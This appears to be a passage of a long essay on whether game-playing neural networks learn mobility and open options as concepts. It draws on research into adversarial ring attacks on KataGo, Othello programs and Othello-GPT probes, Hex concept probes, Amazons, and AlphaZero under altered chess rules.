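Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem with rings:

- **Practice positions:** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of self-play games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** The team trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
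- **A different network:** The team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks that the networks had trained on. New adversaries then beat them:

| Version of KataGo | New attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
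| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, with many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The other attacks all use rings. The differences between the rings seem minor to people and don't make the rings much harder for them to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen, but could not reliably handle slightly different ones. It seems to have learned a collection of shapes instead of the general principle.

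The defences had some effect. The adversaries won less often than the original one had, at least when KataGo searched deeply, and some attacks took more compute to train. The latest network tested was from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be more robust.

The vision transformer reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks, so convolutions cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely has to defend a ring against an opponent that can attack it well, so an error shared by both players can go uncorrected. The same could happen with influence or open options, because self-play pushes a network towards a measure that works in the positions it reaches, and that measure may differ from the human concept in other positions.

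## Othello: networks that found mobility without being given it

Players in Go nearly always have about the same number of legal moves, but in Othello one player may have a dozen while the other has two, both bad. Researchers have trained several Othello networks without giving them any measure of mobility, and some learned to win by leaving the opponent few moves.

Othello, also known as Reversi, is played on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A player places a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The opposing discs in that line then flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot flip any discs misses a turn, but nobody may pass by choice. When neither player can move, usually because the board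 is full, whoever has more discs wins.

### How a player with few discs can win a corner

No move can flip a disc in a corner, because the opponent would need a disc on each side of it. A corner disc also protects discs of the same colour next to it along the edge. The diagonal neighbours of an empty corner (b2, g2, b7 and g7) are usually the worst squares to occupy, because the opponent can often flip a disc there by playing in the corner.

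A player with a positional strategy takes corners and edges and avoids the squares beside empty corners. Beginners often work this out on their own. A player with a mobility strategy also wants the corners, but gets them by leaving the opponent only moves that give them up. Every move must flip opposing discs, starting from an empty square next to one. If White has only a few discs and Black's discs surround them, Black has few possible moves and White has many. Black still has to move, so Black eventually runs out of safe moves and has to play beside the corners.

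In an extreme case described in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981), Rosenbloom's program Iago had 2 discs after 30 moves, while its opponent, The Moor, had 32. But The Moor had almost no freedom left to choose its moves, and Iago won by 51 discs to 13.

Disc count is only a rough guide to mobility, however, and a player who simply minimised it would sometimes get into serious trouble. Rosenbloom also shows a position where Black has 7 discs against White's 39 but only two legal moves, each of which lets White take a corner.

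### The mobility term in Iago

An early version of Iago evaluated positions by adding up fixed values for the squares it held. It lost to the world champion Hiroshi Inoue in 1980, when Inoue made six moves in a row because Iago had no legal reply. Rosenbloom then wrote a new evaluation with two mobility terms, and in January 1981 Iago won all eight of its games at a tournament for Othello programs. Rosenbloom had made other improvements too, so the result does not measure the value of mobility alone.

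The term for current mobility gives a player two points for each square that only that player can move to, and one for each square that both can move to, since either might get there first. If the totals are *p* for the player and *o* for the opponent, then

$$M = 1000 \times \frac{p-o}{p+o+2}$$

Mobility totals of 4 and 1 give a score of 428, while 15 and 11 give 142, even though the difference between the totals is larger. A player with one move left will probably have to make a bad one soon, whereas a player with 11 still has plenty of choice. Stockfish's hand-written mobility term, by contrast, subtracts one side's total from the other's.

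Iago also estimates potential mobility, the moves that a player may get later. It counts the opposing discs next to empty squares, the empty squares next to opposing discs, and all the neighbouring pairs of an opposing disc and an empty square. It compares the two players on each count with the formula above, and adds the three results to get *P*. The evaluation at move *n* is

$$(312 + 6.24n)\,E + 36\,I + w_n M + 99\,P$$

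where *E* measures how secure each side's edge discs are and *I* counts secure discs elsewhere. The weight $w_n$ is 50 + 2*n* up to move 25 and 75 + *n* after that. At move 25, *E* has a weight of 468 and *M* a weight of 100, so a clear gain on an edge outweighs mobility. Mobility matters mainly in the middle of the game, before either side has made such a gain. Norvig (1991), in *othello2.lisp*, approximated the evaluation with plain counts of legal moves but kept the same ratio.

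Rosenbloom applied Iago's measures to a game from the 1980 world championship and found that every lead in legal moves followed a peak in potential mobility. However, Takuya Mimura never turned his early lead in potential mobility into a lead in legal moves, and he lost 43–21.

Iago's main weakness here was counting bad moves towards its mobility. In a game against the program Aldaron, Iago had 11 legal moves at move 42, but seven of them gave up a corner at once. Like Sämisch against Nimzowitsch, it had plenty of mobility but few good options. Its evaluation stayed positive until its search reached the point where it would have to play one of the bad moves, and then fell sharply. Iago won only because Aldaron made a mistake on move 59.

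### Networks trained against an opponent with no mobility term

In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1995) tested whether networks could find a mobility strategy without help. Success would be impressive because the strategy seems hard for people to discover. They cite a common belief that it was discovered only once, in Japan, and that everyone else learned it from players there.

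Each network received the positions of its own and the opponent's discs and scored every square on the board. A separate program then played the legal move with the highest score, without searching ahead. The networks never had to learn which moves were legal, so a preference for mobility could not be a by-product of learning the rules, as it might partly be in AlphaZero.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen trained the networks by artificial evolution. Each network had a code that specified its layout and weights. In each generation, the 12 best of 50 networks produced 24 offspring, whose codes combined those of their parents, with a few random changes. These offspring replaced the worst networks.

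The first opponent moved at random. The networks soon learned to take corners and edges and to avoid the squares next to empty corners, and within 100 generations the best ones won 97% of their games.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen then tested the same population against a program that searched three moves ahead and used a positional strategy similar to Iago's. They left out Iago's mobility term to give the networks a weakness to exploit. At first the networks did very badly, but after 2,000 generations the best ones won 70% of their games. They still took corners whenever they could, but they now gave less priority to edges and more to moves that flipped few discs and controlled the centre.

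In ten games that a network won, it kept few discs until about move 54 of 60, then gained many. In the middle and late game, it had about twice as many available moves as the searching program.

These figures come only from games the network won, and winners may well have more moves whatever their strategy. A comparison against the random mover is more convincing, because the random mover doesn't try to collect discs:

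| | Before training against the searcher | After training against the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Network's discs at move 40 | 25 | 16 |
| Random mover's discs at move 40 | 20 | 29 |

The network therefore kept few discs even when its opponent did nothing to cause it.

#### A game against the researchers

Moriarty and Miikkulainen also published a game they played against one of the networks. Playing Black, they held nearly all the edge squares late in the middle game, though no corners. By positional standards, they were doing very well.

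The network then played f2, which left Black with only three legal moves, b2, g2 and g7. Each was diagonally next to an empty corner and led to the loss of a corner. The network went on to take all four corners, flip every black disc on the edges and win 48–16. Black's edge discs, which had looked like an advantage, were easy to flip without corners to protect them.

David Shaman, the 1993 world champion, studied transcripts of the networks' games against the searching program and concluded that the networks played for mobility. Most of their moves were good for mobility and had no obvious drawbacks, though only a few were moves that all top players would choose. He compared the networks to a person who had recently learned about mobility, was "not very good yet", and often went back to positional play when unsure what to do.

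#### What brought about the change

The networks changed their style of play only after they faced an opponent against which the old style worked badly. A network that already beats a random mover 97% of the time gains little by changing. The searching program was better at positional play than the networks, so they kept ending up with few discs. Moriarty and Miikkulainen suggest that the networks then learned to win from such positions by improving their mobility.

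Training against the searching program also lasted 20 times as long, so the extra time may have contributed. But time and a suitable opponent were not enough. The researchers also evolved networks with a fixed layout, which learned to beat the random mover 97% of the time. After 2,000 generations against the searching program, the best of these won only 7% of its games.

Nobody gave the networks a mobility term, but the choice of opponent was a strong hint, because they had to beat a single program whose known weakness was mobility. In preliminary experiments against Bill, a stronger program that combined positional and mobility strategies, no network found a way to win. Moriarty and Miikkulainen suggest that there may be no unknown strategy that beats such a program, but the networks may also have been too weak without search.

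Nobody looked inside these networks, so it is unclear whether they responded to mobility itself. A network could get most of the benefit from a simpler rule, such as keeping few discs and staying near the centre. Rosenbloom's position with 7 discs against 39 suggests a test in which a network chooses between a move that leaves it with few discs and few options and a move that leaves it with more of both. A network that followed the simpler rule would wrongly choose the first move.

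### Networks that learned by playing each other

Moriarty and Miikkulainen proposed evolving networks against each other so that the opponents would improve too. Chong, Ku and colleagues used this method in *Evolved neural networks learning Othello strategies* (2003). Their networks scored positions for a search, and tournaments decided which ones survived. Over 1,000 generations, the networks' play went from random to positional and then to mobility-based. AlphaZero probably also came to value mobility later, after material.

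This is better evidence of rediscovery, because the experimenters did not have to choose an opponent with a gap in its evaluation. Once most of the population played positionally, a network that restricted its opponents' moves would presumably have won more often and left more offspring.

But the evidence that the networks played for mobility is less direct. Chong and colleagues tracked the change of style through matches against programs that had fixed evaluations and searched further ahead. Beating a positional program shows that a network is strong, but not necessarily that it plays for mobility. Moriarty and Miikkulainen's counts of both sides' legal moves are more specific evidence.

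The search also complicates the result of *Observing the evolution of neural networks learning to play the game of Othello* (Chong, Tan and White, 2005), in which the networks looked two half-moves ahead. Such a search scores each move by the opponent's best reply, and an opponent with two replies is less likely to have a very damaging one than an opponent with ten. The search therefore tends to favour moves that restrict the opponent, even when the network that scores the positions has no measure of mobility. Moriarty and Miikkulainen's networks had no search, so this cannot explain their style.

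#### Help with the geometry of the board

The 2005 networks reached master level and beat programs that searched deeper, although they always played Black, which the researchers considered a handicap. Chong, Tan and White attribute this success partly to a first layer that gave the networks information about the spatial relationships between squares. A plain network receives 64 separate numbers and has to use the results of games to learn which squares lie on the same line.

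Porter and LeGrand report in *Evaluating Approaches to Evolving Neural Reversi Players* that the 2005 networks without this layer were much harder to train and never played at a comparable level. Their own networks had neither the layer nor a search. After 10,000 generations, these networks could beat random players but did badly against human novices and simple programs.

*Spatial Processing Layer Effects on the Evolution of Neural Networks* (Lin and White, 2009) compared several ways of giving a network spatial information about the board. The best results came from grouping the squares that a chess queen could attack from a given square. An Othello move flips discs along these lines, so the grouping helps a network find legal moves without indicating that having more of them is good.

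Most of Lin and White's evolved networks, using no search, beat a positional program that looked four half-moves ahead and a disc-counting program that looked six ahead. But to Lin and White's surprise, the networks had difficulty beating a simple mobility program that looked only two ahead. This result suggests that networks can learn to beat positional play without mastering mobility, and that playing against each other does not guarantee mastery.

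### Looking for mobility in the weights

In *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello*, Leouski and Utgoff (1996) looked inside an early network that learned through self-play. They trained it on about 15,000 games by moving its forecast for each position towards the result of a two-move search. They also built in some human knowledge, namely the symmetry of the board and separate parts of the network for the opening, middle and end of the game.

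The network won more than 75% of its games against Wystan, a program whose evaluation included mobility, and it played as though it understood the concept. To find out what it had learned, Leouski and Utgoff approximated its output with a polynomial:

$$V \approx c_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the network has a disc on square *i*, −1 if the opponent does, and 0 if the square is empty. The coefficient $c_i$ is the value of holding square *i*, and $c_{ij}$ measures how that value depends on who holds square *j*.

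The single-square coefficients roughly matched the positional strategy. Corners had high values, and their diagonal neighbours had negative values that became less negative as the game went on. Leouski and Utgoff could not find a concept of mobility in the weights. They suggested that the network may have preferred discs near the centre to discs further out, and gained mobility as a side effect.

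One result hinted at mobility. The network, playing Black, gave a much higher score to a position where it could move to c1 than to a similar position where c1 was already occupied. But it may have been responding to the disc on c1 rather than to the lost move.

The network's layout makes it unlikely that it measured mobility fully. Each hidden unit received only the ten squares in one triangular section of the board, but a line of discs can cross between sections, so no single unit could check all the legal moves. The network could still approximate their number by adding up many local patterns.

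Othello allows a cleaner version of this test than chess does, because changing the colour of one disc in the middle of the board can add or remove several legal moves without changing any corner or edge. One extra disc is worth little early in the game, because the players will flip most discs many times before the end. Researchers could compare changes that take away many of the opponent's moves with changes to similar squares that take away none. If the network's forecast rose more after the changes that removed moves, it would be responding to mobility and not just to where the discs are.

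### Othello-GPT and legal moves without a winner

The best-known research on the internals of an Othello network is on Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it only to predict the next move from the earlier ones, using 20 million games in which both sides played random legal moves. The training data did not include the board, and there was no reward for winning.

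The games contain no information about which moves are good, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. With four legal moves, each should get 25%. The number of moves therefore follows directly from the output:

$$\text{number of moves} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_m p(m)\ln p(m)$$

With four equal probabilities, *H* is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and $e^H$ is 4, the number of legal moves. A well-trained Othello-GPT must therefore contain accurate information about the mobility of the player to move. We can't infer from this whether mobility helps a player win. If the model gave more probability to moves that improve mobility, its predictions of random games would get worse.

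Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how the model represents the rules. Every move was legal in 885 of the 1,000 games they generated with it. Linear probes on the activations after the sixth of its eight layers classified each square as empty or occupied by one side or the other with 99.4% accuracy.

They also took games made up of random legal moves, replaced one move with an illegal one, and fitted probes to the activations at that move. A probe that only had to distinguish legal from illegal moves was right 89% of the time. Another had to choose between a legal move and three kinds of violation:

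- a move to an occupied square
- a move to an empty square that flips nothing for either player
- a move that would have been legal only for the opponent

The probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the model's activations carry some information about which moves belong to which player. But the probe classifies one move at a time, after the model has received it, so this does not show that the model keeps a count of the opponent's moves. Cao and colleagues leave interventions on these rule violations to future work. They note that earlier researchers changed the model's next move by changing its internal representation of the board, which shows that the model uses that representation to predict legal moves.

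A version trained on championship games may have learned a mobility strategy from players who were trying to win, but Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues found it unreliable even about the rules. It could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

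An AlphaZero-type agent would be a better subject, since it learns both which moves are likely and who is likely to win. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed such an agent for concepts in Hex, as McGrath and colleagues did in chess, but I found no comparable study of mobility in Othello. Othello-GPT would be a useful control for such a study. A probe would probably find the current player's move count in both networks, so finding it in the AlphaZero-type agent would be little evidence of what that agent values. If Iago's potential mobility were much easier to read from the agent than from Othello-GPT, that would be better evidence, because a network can predict the next random move without estimating which moves may become available later.

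## Hex and other games as tests of how general mobility is

In Hex, both players always have the same number of legal moves, whereas in Go the numbers are only close. The players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides. Stones never move or leave the board, and either player may fill any empty cell. With 21 stones on a 9 × 9 board, for example, both players have 60 legal moves. This makes Hex a good game for testing whether a learner has a notion of open options that goes beyond counting moves.

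### How a bridge keeps two options open

Seymour, in *Hex*, a strategy guide, gives an example with white stones on c6 and e5. They don't touch each other, but two empty cells, d5 and d6, each touch both of them:

```
               d5 (empty)
c6 (White)                   e5 (White)
               d6 (empty)
```

White can join the two stones through either d5 or d6, so if Black plays one, White plays the other. Players call this pattern a bridge. White can leave it unfinished until Black attacks it, so a player who builds bridges crosses the board faster than one who places each stone next to the last.

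The link is safe only because White has two ways to complete it. If there were only one cell between the stones, Black would take it. A third cell would add much less than the second did, since it would only let White ignore one attack. Stockfish's hand-written bonuses also rose most over a piece's first few squares, though the effect there was far weaker.

The two options also have to be independent. If a single black stone attacks two bridges at once, White can save only one of them. Even a bridge that holds can put White at a disadvantage, because Black may play into it to gain a useful stone while White has to reply.

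One Hex program quantified this idea by measuring an empty cell's distance from an edge by the second-best route, since the opponent can block the best one. Suppose a cell's neighbours are 2, 5 and 6 steps from the edge. The ordinary distance is 2 + 1 = 3, but the second-best distance is 5 + 1 = 6. A cell whose two nearest neighbours are both 3 steps from the edge has a second-best distance of 4. Unlike a move count, this measure counts only alternatives that help the player reach the goal.

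### Probing a Hex agent for bridges

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* looks for such patterns in an AlphaZero-type agent that an earlier researcher trained on a 9 × 9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units, and its search runs 64 simulations per move. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that combines search with hand-written rules for finding connections.

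Lovering and colleagues tested nine concepts:

- four patterns that link stones inside the board: the bridge and three larger ones called the crescent, trapezoid and span
- patterns that link a stone to an edge
- two patterns involving ladders, which in Hex are runs of forced moves along an edge: the bottleneck, where the defender holds, and the escape, where a stone further along lets the attacker through
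- dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them
- captured cells, which in effect already belong to one player

The linking patterns are the ones that resemble open options, because in each of them the owner has an answer to every attack.

#### What the probes could read

For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes on every layer. To see how much a probe could learn without Hex geometry, they also scrambled the boards, rearranging the cells in the same way each time. A concept's score was the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones.

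Scores were high for short-term patterns, which were already connected to the player's edges and would win at once if used. They were slightly lower for long-term patterns, which were not connected to the edges, and lower still for dead and captured cells.

The boards without a bridge contained the same stones in random places, but did not include broken bridges, which are pairs of stones a bridge apart with one of the cells between them already taken. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting only the relative position of the two stones, and not whether both ways of connecting them were still open. Adding broken bridges to the test would be a simple way to check which of these the probe detected.

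#### What the agent could do

The team also tested whether the agent could use each pattern, with 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, a bridge was the last gap in the agent's winning chain. The opponent played into one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent had to take the other or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven linking and ladder patterns to win.

The agent did worse at avoiding dead and captured cells, which it still filled in 25% of the tests. This may not be a gap in its knowledge, because its training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one self-play position where three intact bridges already guaranteed the win, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations.

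The agent's moves began to improve on these tests about halfway through training. The full agent, which uses search, improved before the network's policy did without search, and both improved before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first, and that the network learns them as it is trained to copy the search.

The order is plausible, but "discovers" may be too strong a word for the bridge. Completing the bridge ends the game, so a search can find the right reply by trying moves until one wins, without any concept of a bridge. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the same search did not improve until halfway through training. The search probably depended on the network for which moves to try.

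#### Where the patterns appear in the network

Probes detect short-term patterns best in the last layers and long-term patterns best in the middle ones. The team suggests this may be because recognising an immediately winning pattern requires information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine. Short-term patterns also directly affect the next move, which may explain why they appear near the output. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed a similar arrangement.

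The network can therefore represent the same two empty cells differently depending on what they are worth, even though a count of open options would be the same.

The network also had to learn the board's geometry, because its input is a flat list of cells that does not show which ones touch. The team compared the first layer's weights for different cells and found that the weights of neighbouring cells gradually became similar. This happened at about the same time as the first concepts appeared, so the network does not seem to learn the board before the concepts.

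The agent contains information about patterns such as the bridge and can act on them, but that it does so using this information is an assumption. Lovering and colleagues did not alter the activations or test whether failing to recognise a bridge causes the agent to fail to use it.

### Amazons, where the last player to move wins

Amazons is near the opposite extreme, because a player who cannot move loses. *An Evaluation Function for the Game of Amazons* (Lieberum, 2004) describes the rules and the evaluation in AMAZONG, the program that won the 2002 Computer Olympiad tournament. Each player has four pieces called amazons on a 10 × 10 board. On each turn, a player moves an amazon like a chess queen and then shoots an arrow from it, which also travels like a queen and permanently blocks the square where it lands. White has 2,176 possible first moves.

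Who is winning in Amazons depends on how many turns each player has left, not on how many legal moves each has. Suppose an amazon stands at the end of a walled-off row with three empty squares. It can move to any of the three and then shoot at any of the three squares it does not occupy, including the one it left. That makes nine legal moves, but each turn fills one square, so the player has only three turns left there.

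AMAZONG's main term therefore estimates territory by assigning each empty square to the player who can reach it in fewer moves. Early in the game, this estimate doesn't reflect the danger of a trapped amazon, because the player's other amazons can still reach most of the board. Lieberum added a mobility term to correct this.

For each amazon, the term adds up the empty neighbours of every square that the amazon can reach in one move and the opponent can also reach. Squares next to the amazon count in full, those two steps away count half, and those three steps away count a quarter. In one example, the total is 24 + 20/2 + 5/4 = 35.25. The term measures access to the contested part of the board, so an amazon sealed inside its own area scores 0 even if it has several moves there.

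According to experienced players, the penalty for an amazon enclosed early in the game should be at least 10 points. The penalty shrinks to zero as the players' areas become separate. In a game against the former computer champion 8QP, AMAZONG enclosed an enemy amazon on move 13. Its full evaluation then differed from a simple territory count by more than 18 points and came close to the final result, a win by 8. Lieberum chose this one game as an illustration, but it shows that restriction can matter long before it affects the territory count.

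### When having to move does harm

Having more moves is useful partly because a player can ignore the bad ones. This doesn't help in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse and passing is not allowed. For example, suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other one. Whoever has to move has five king moves, but each leaves the pawn undefended and loses the game.

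The mobility difference here is zero, and adding more harmless-looking king moves would not change the result. One spare pawn move would change it, because the player who had it could play it and leave the opponent to move. A useful measure of options would have to count moves that preserve the position separately from moves that give something away. Sämisch's position against Nimzowitsch shows the same problem in the middlegame.

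Amazons has zugzwang too. Lieberum shows an area where Black seems to have three squares left but can use only two if Black has to move there first. Lovering and colleagues cite the chess commentator Antonio Radić's analysis of a game in which, in his view, AlphaZero beat Stockfish by zugzwang. A deep search could find such a win even if the network had no concept of zugzwang.

Losing chess changes the value of moves in another way. A player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, and must capture whenever possible. After 1.e4 b5, White would have 29 legal moves in ordinary chess, but in losing chess the only legal move is to take the b5 pawn with the bishop. Opening the bishop's diagonal gave it more mobility, but also allowed Black to force it to capture.

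So in losing chess, gaining a capture can reduce a player's options, because it makes every quiet move illegal. Limiting the opponent's choice is still powerful, and Black does it here by giving up a pawn. But we can't tell from the rules alone whether the player with more legal moves is usually better off. Counting quiet moves and captures separately would probably be more informative than counting them together.

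### Mobility as a default in unfamiliar games

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game it has never seen and must start playing soon afterwards. Its programmer cannot write in any advice about that game, so a measure of mobility is attractive because it needs only the rules. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, made relative mobility one of three parts of an automatically built evaluation, alongside the expected payoff *P* and the chance *T* that the game is about to end. Clune calls it control:

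$$C = \frac{m_{\text{red}} - m_{\text{black}}}{\max(m_{\text{red}} + m_{\text{black}})}$$

Here *m* is a player's number of moves, and the maximum is over a sample of positions. The evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

$$v = TP + (1-T)\left[S_C(50 + 50C) + S_P P\right]$$

The weights $S_C$ and $S_P$ add up to 1 and depend on how steadily each quantity changes during play. As the game nears its end, *T* rises and mobility counts for less, much as AMAZONG's penalty for trapped amazons shrinks.

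During play, the program estimates *C* from simpler features rather than counting moves. The estimate comes from a regression on positions from random games. For chess, the program found no useful features for the payoff, so its entire evaluation was an estimate of mobility. The weights were 0.097 for a queen, 0.092 for a rook, 0.042 for a bishop, 0.039 for a knight and 0.004 for a pawn.

This is the usual order of the pieces, derived from the rules alone. If a knight is worth 3, a pawn is worth 0.3, a bishop 3.2, a rook 7.1 and a queen 7.5. The knight does much better than in the empty-board calculation, probably because random games leave many pieces in the way, but the pawn's value is still far too low.

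Clune then played the program against a version that scored each position as if the game had just ended. The program with the new evaluation averaged 100 points to 0 in chess, 75 to 25 in Othello and 59 to 41 in a form of checkers. The chess result is less impressive than it looks, because the other version's scoring gave it almost no information before checkmate.

The Othello result does not support mobility either. The program found no steady features that predicted *C*, so it dropped the term and valued only corners and edges. Mobility in Othello depends on how the discs are arranged, not how many there are, so the weakness was in the features used to represent it.

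#### Tests in 695 games

Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021), in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, provide much broader evidence. They used Ludii, a system that contains hundreds of mostly traditional board games, and chose the 695 in which two or more players take turns and nothing is hidden. For each game, they had programs play each other, each searching two moves ahead and scoring positions by a single measure. They also tested every measure in reverse so that, for instance, a program tried to have as few available moves as possible.

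One measure of mobility counts legal moves, and another counts the different squares those moves lead to. The second is Ludii's "influence" measure, which has little to do with influence in Go.

| Measure | Average win rate | Games where it alone did best | Average win rate, reversed | Games where the reverse alone did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces owned | 62.1% | 181 (26.0%) | 39.9% | 12 (1.7%) |
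| Legal moves | 57.8% | 65 (9.4%) | 43.6% | 13 (1.9%) |
| Different destinations | 57.6% | 53 (7.6%) | 44.7% | 6 (0.9%) |
| Progress towards a line of pieces | 54.9% | 73 (10.5%) | 44.3% | 3 (0.4%) |
| None (every position scores 0) | 48.5% | 0 | | |

Mobility is therefore a good default, second only to material on average. The 9.4% figure probably understates how often mobility matters, because the two mobility measures are so similar that they split the first places between them. One or the other did best in 118 games, or 17%.

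These results also bear on Turing's objection that winners may have more moves without mobility being worth pursuing. Slater only observed games, whereas these programs tried to increase their number of moves and won more often than programs with no preference. This is more than a correlation, but the opponents were weak and the searches shallow, so it does not show that a strong player should maximise mobility.

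In 13 games, the best approach was to have as few moves as possible. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the team compared many measures in each game. The rest could well be games with compulsory captures or games in which players try to lose their pieces.

The usefulness of each measure also depends on the game's rules, and a program can partly predict it from them. Stephenson and colleagues trained a model to choose a measure based on the elements in a game's description. Its choices had an expected win rate of 71.0%, compared with 62.1% for always counting pieces. An agent with a useful general notion of options would need to make similar adjustments, including reversing its preference in some games.

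### AlphaZero under altered chess rules

These comparisons all involve games that differ in many ways at once. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) changed one rule of chess at a time and trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each of nine variants. Several of the changes give pawns more moves, so they show how a piece's value changes with its mobility.

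The team estimated piece values by fitting weights to piece counts to predict the results of 10,000 fast self-play games per variant, then scaled the weights so that a pawn was worth 1. McGrath and colleagues later used a similar method, but predicted the network's forecasts instead of game results. The last column of the table shows how much more a pawn is worth, relative to a knight, than in ordinary chess.

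| Variant | What pawns can do | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Pawn's gain against the knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | |
| Pawn one square | never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 3% |
| Semi-torpedo | also move two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 | 12% |
| Pawn-back | also move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 | 15% |
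| Torpedo | move one or two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 36% |
| Pawn-sideways | also move sideways one square | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 69% |

The two largest changes are hard to explain as noise. Banning castling, delaying it or counting stalemate as a win does not change how knights or pawns move, and under those rules the knight's value stayed between 2.95 and 3.14. The rook's value ranged from 4.76 to 5.37 in the same three variants, so its smaller changes in the table mean little.

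Pawns gained value when they gained moves, but the number of moves does not fully explain the size of the gain. An unobstructed pawn in the middle of the board has two quiet moves in both Torpedo and Pawn-back chess, yet the extra forward move in Torpedo raised the pawn's value by 36%, while the backward move in Pawn-back raised it by only 15%. A forward move also brings promotion closer, and 28.7% of Torpedo games included a pawn that promoted with a double step.

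Promotion less obviously explains the effect of the sideways move, which was the largest even though the move does not bring a pawn nearer to the last rank. Kramnik, who also studied these games, noted that players in this variant cannot create permanent weaknesses in the opponent's pawns, because the opponent can rearrange them. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all AlphaZero's moves. The gain seems to come from flexibility, although a pawn that can step around an obstacle is also harder to stop.

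Taking moves away did not have the opposite effect. When pawns lost their double step, their value against the knight rose by 3%, which is within the range of the unrelated variants. Each pawn loses only one opportunity per game, so a clear fall may have been unlikely.

These values describe what won games between copies of AlphaZero. The team fitted them to game results and did not probe the networks. The values show that pawns are worth a different amount in successful play under new rules, which would push a network to learn the difference. They cannot show whether each network measures mobility or simply learns a new value for a pawn.

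#### Making a lack of moves decisive

In one chess variant, a player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins instead of drawing. This makes chess slightly more like Amazons. If running out of moves were an important danger in ordinary positions, the change should have affected play throughout the game.

Counting stalemate as a win had little effect on AlphaZero's chess. With a minute per move, White's average score rose from 50.8% to 51.1%. Stalemate ended 37.2% of the decisive games, but AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Kramnik thought the new rule mattered mainly in certain endgames. Mobility in chess is evidently valuable mostly for reasons other than the risk of running out of moves.

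#### Legal moves and plausible moves

Tomašev and colleagues also used a measure closer to how many options a player has open. They calculated $e^H$ from the probabilities that AlphaZero's policy head gives to each move. The same formula turns Othello-GPT's output into a number of legal moves, but AlphaZero's policy favours good moves, so here the result is the number of moves that are plausible under the policy.

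Over the first 20 half-moves of ordinary chess, their figures work out to about 26 legal moves per turn, of which about 4.2 are plausible. A rule change can move the two numbers in opposite directions. Removing the pawn's double step cuts White's legal first moves from 20 to 12 but raises the average number of plausible moves to about 7. Torpedo chess adds legal moves but lowers the average number of plausible ones to about 4.0.

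In ordinary chess, White had more plausible moves than Black after both 1.e4 and 1.Nf3, and the difference shrank as White's first-move advantage wore off. This is consistent with a link between having more good options and having a better position, although the team compared only these two openings.

However, variants with more plausible moves did not give either player a better position, and those with the most tended to produce the most draws. In a slow game, players often have many moves to choose from because none of them changes much. A player in a sharp position may be winning with only one good move.

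## Why more moves predict winning, and whether networks learn a general notion of options

A player who never makes mistakes gains nothing from extra inferior moves. If *Q*(*s*, *m*) is the result of playing move *m* in position *s*, with best play by both sides afterwards, then the position is worth

$$V(s) = \max_m Q(s, m)$$

In the games Slater studied, winners had more legal moves than losers, and in most kinds of board game, programs that try only to have more moves beat programs with no preference. Extra moves don't always help, though. If White has one winning move and 30 losing ones, White can win with or without the losing ones.

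### The best of many uncertain moves

In a game as complicated as chess, players don't know *Q* in advance. Suppose that each move is worth a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The probability that all *n* moves are worth *x* or less is $x^n$, so the best move is worth on average

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

That is 0.50 for one move, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.90 for nine. The first few moves add the most, as in Turing's and Stockfish's formulas. In the Danish Gambit position, 29 moves give 0.967 and 48 give 0.980, so White's 19 extra moves would add only about 0.013.

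This does not contradict the argument about perfect play. The number of moves helps a player estimate how good the best move is before examining them, but it is useless once the player knows what each move is worth. A value head has to predict the result without trying any moves, so the number could help it.

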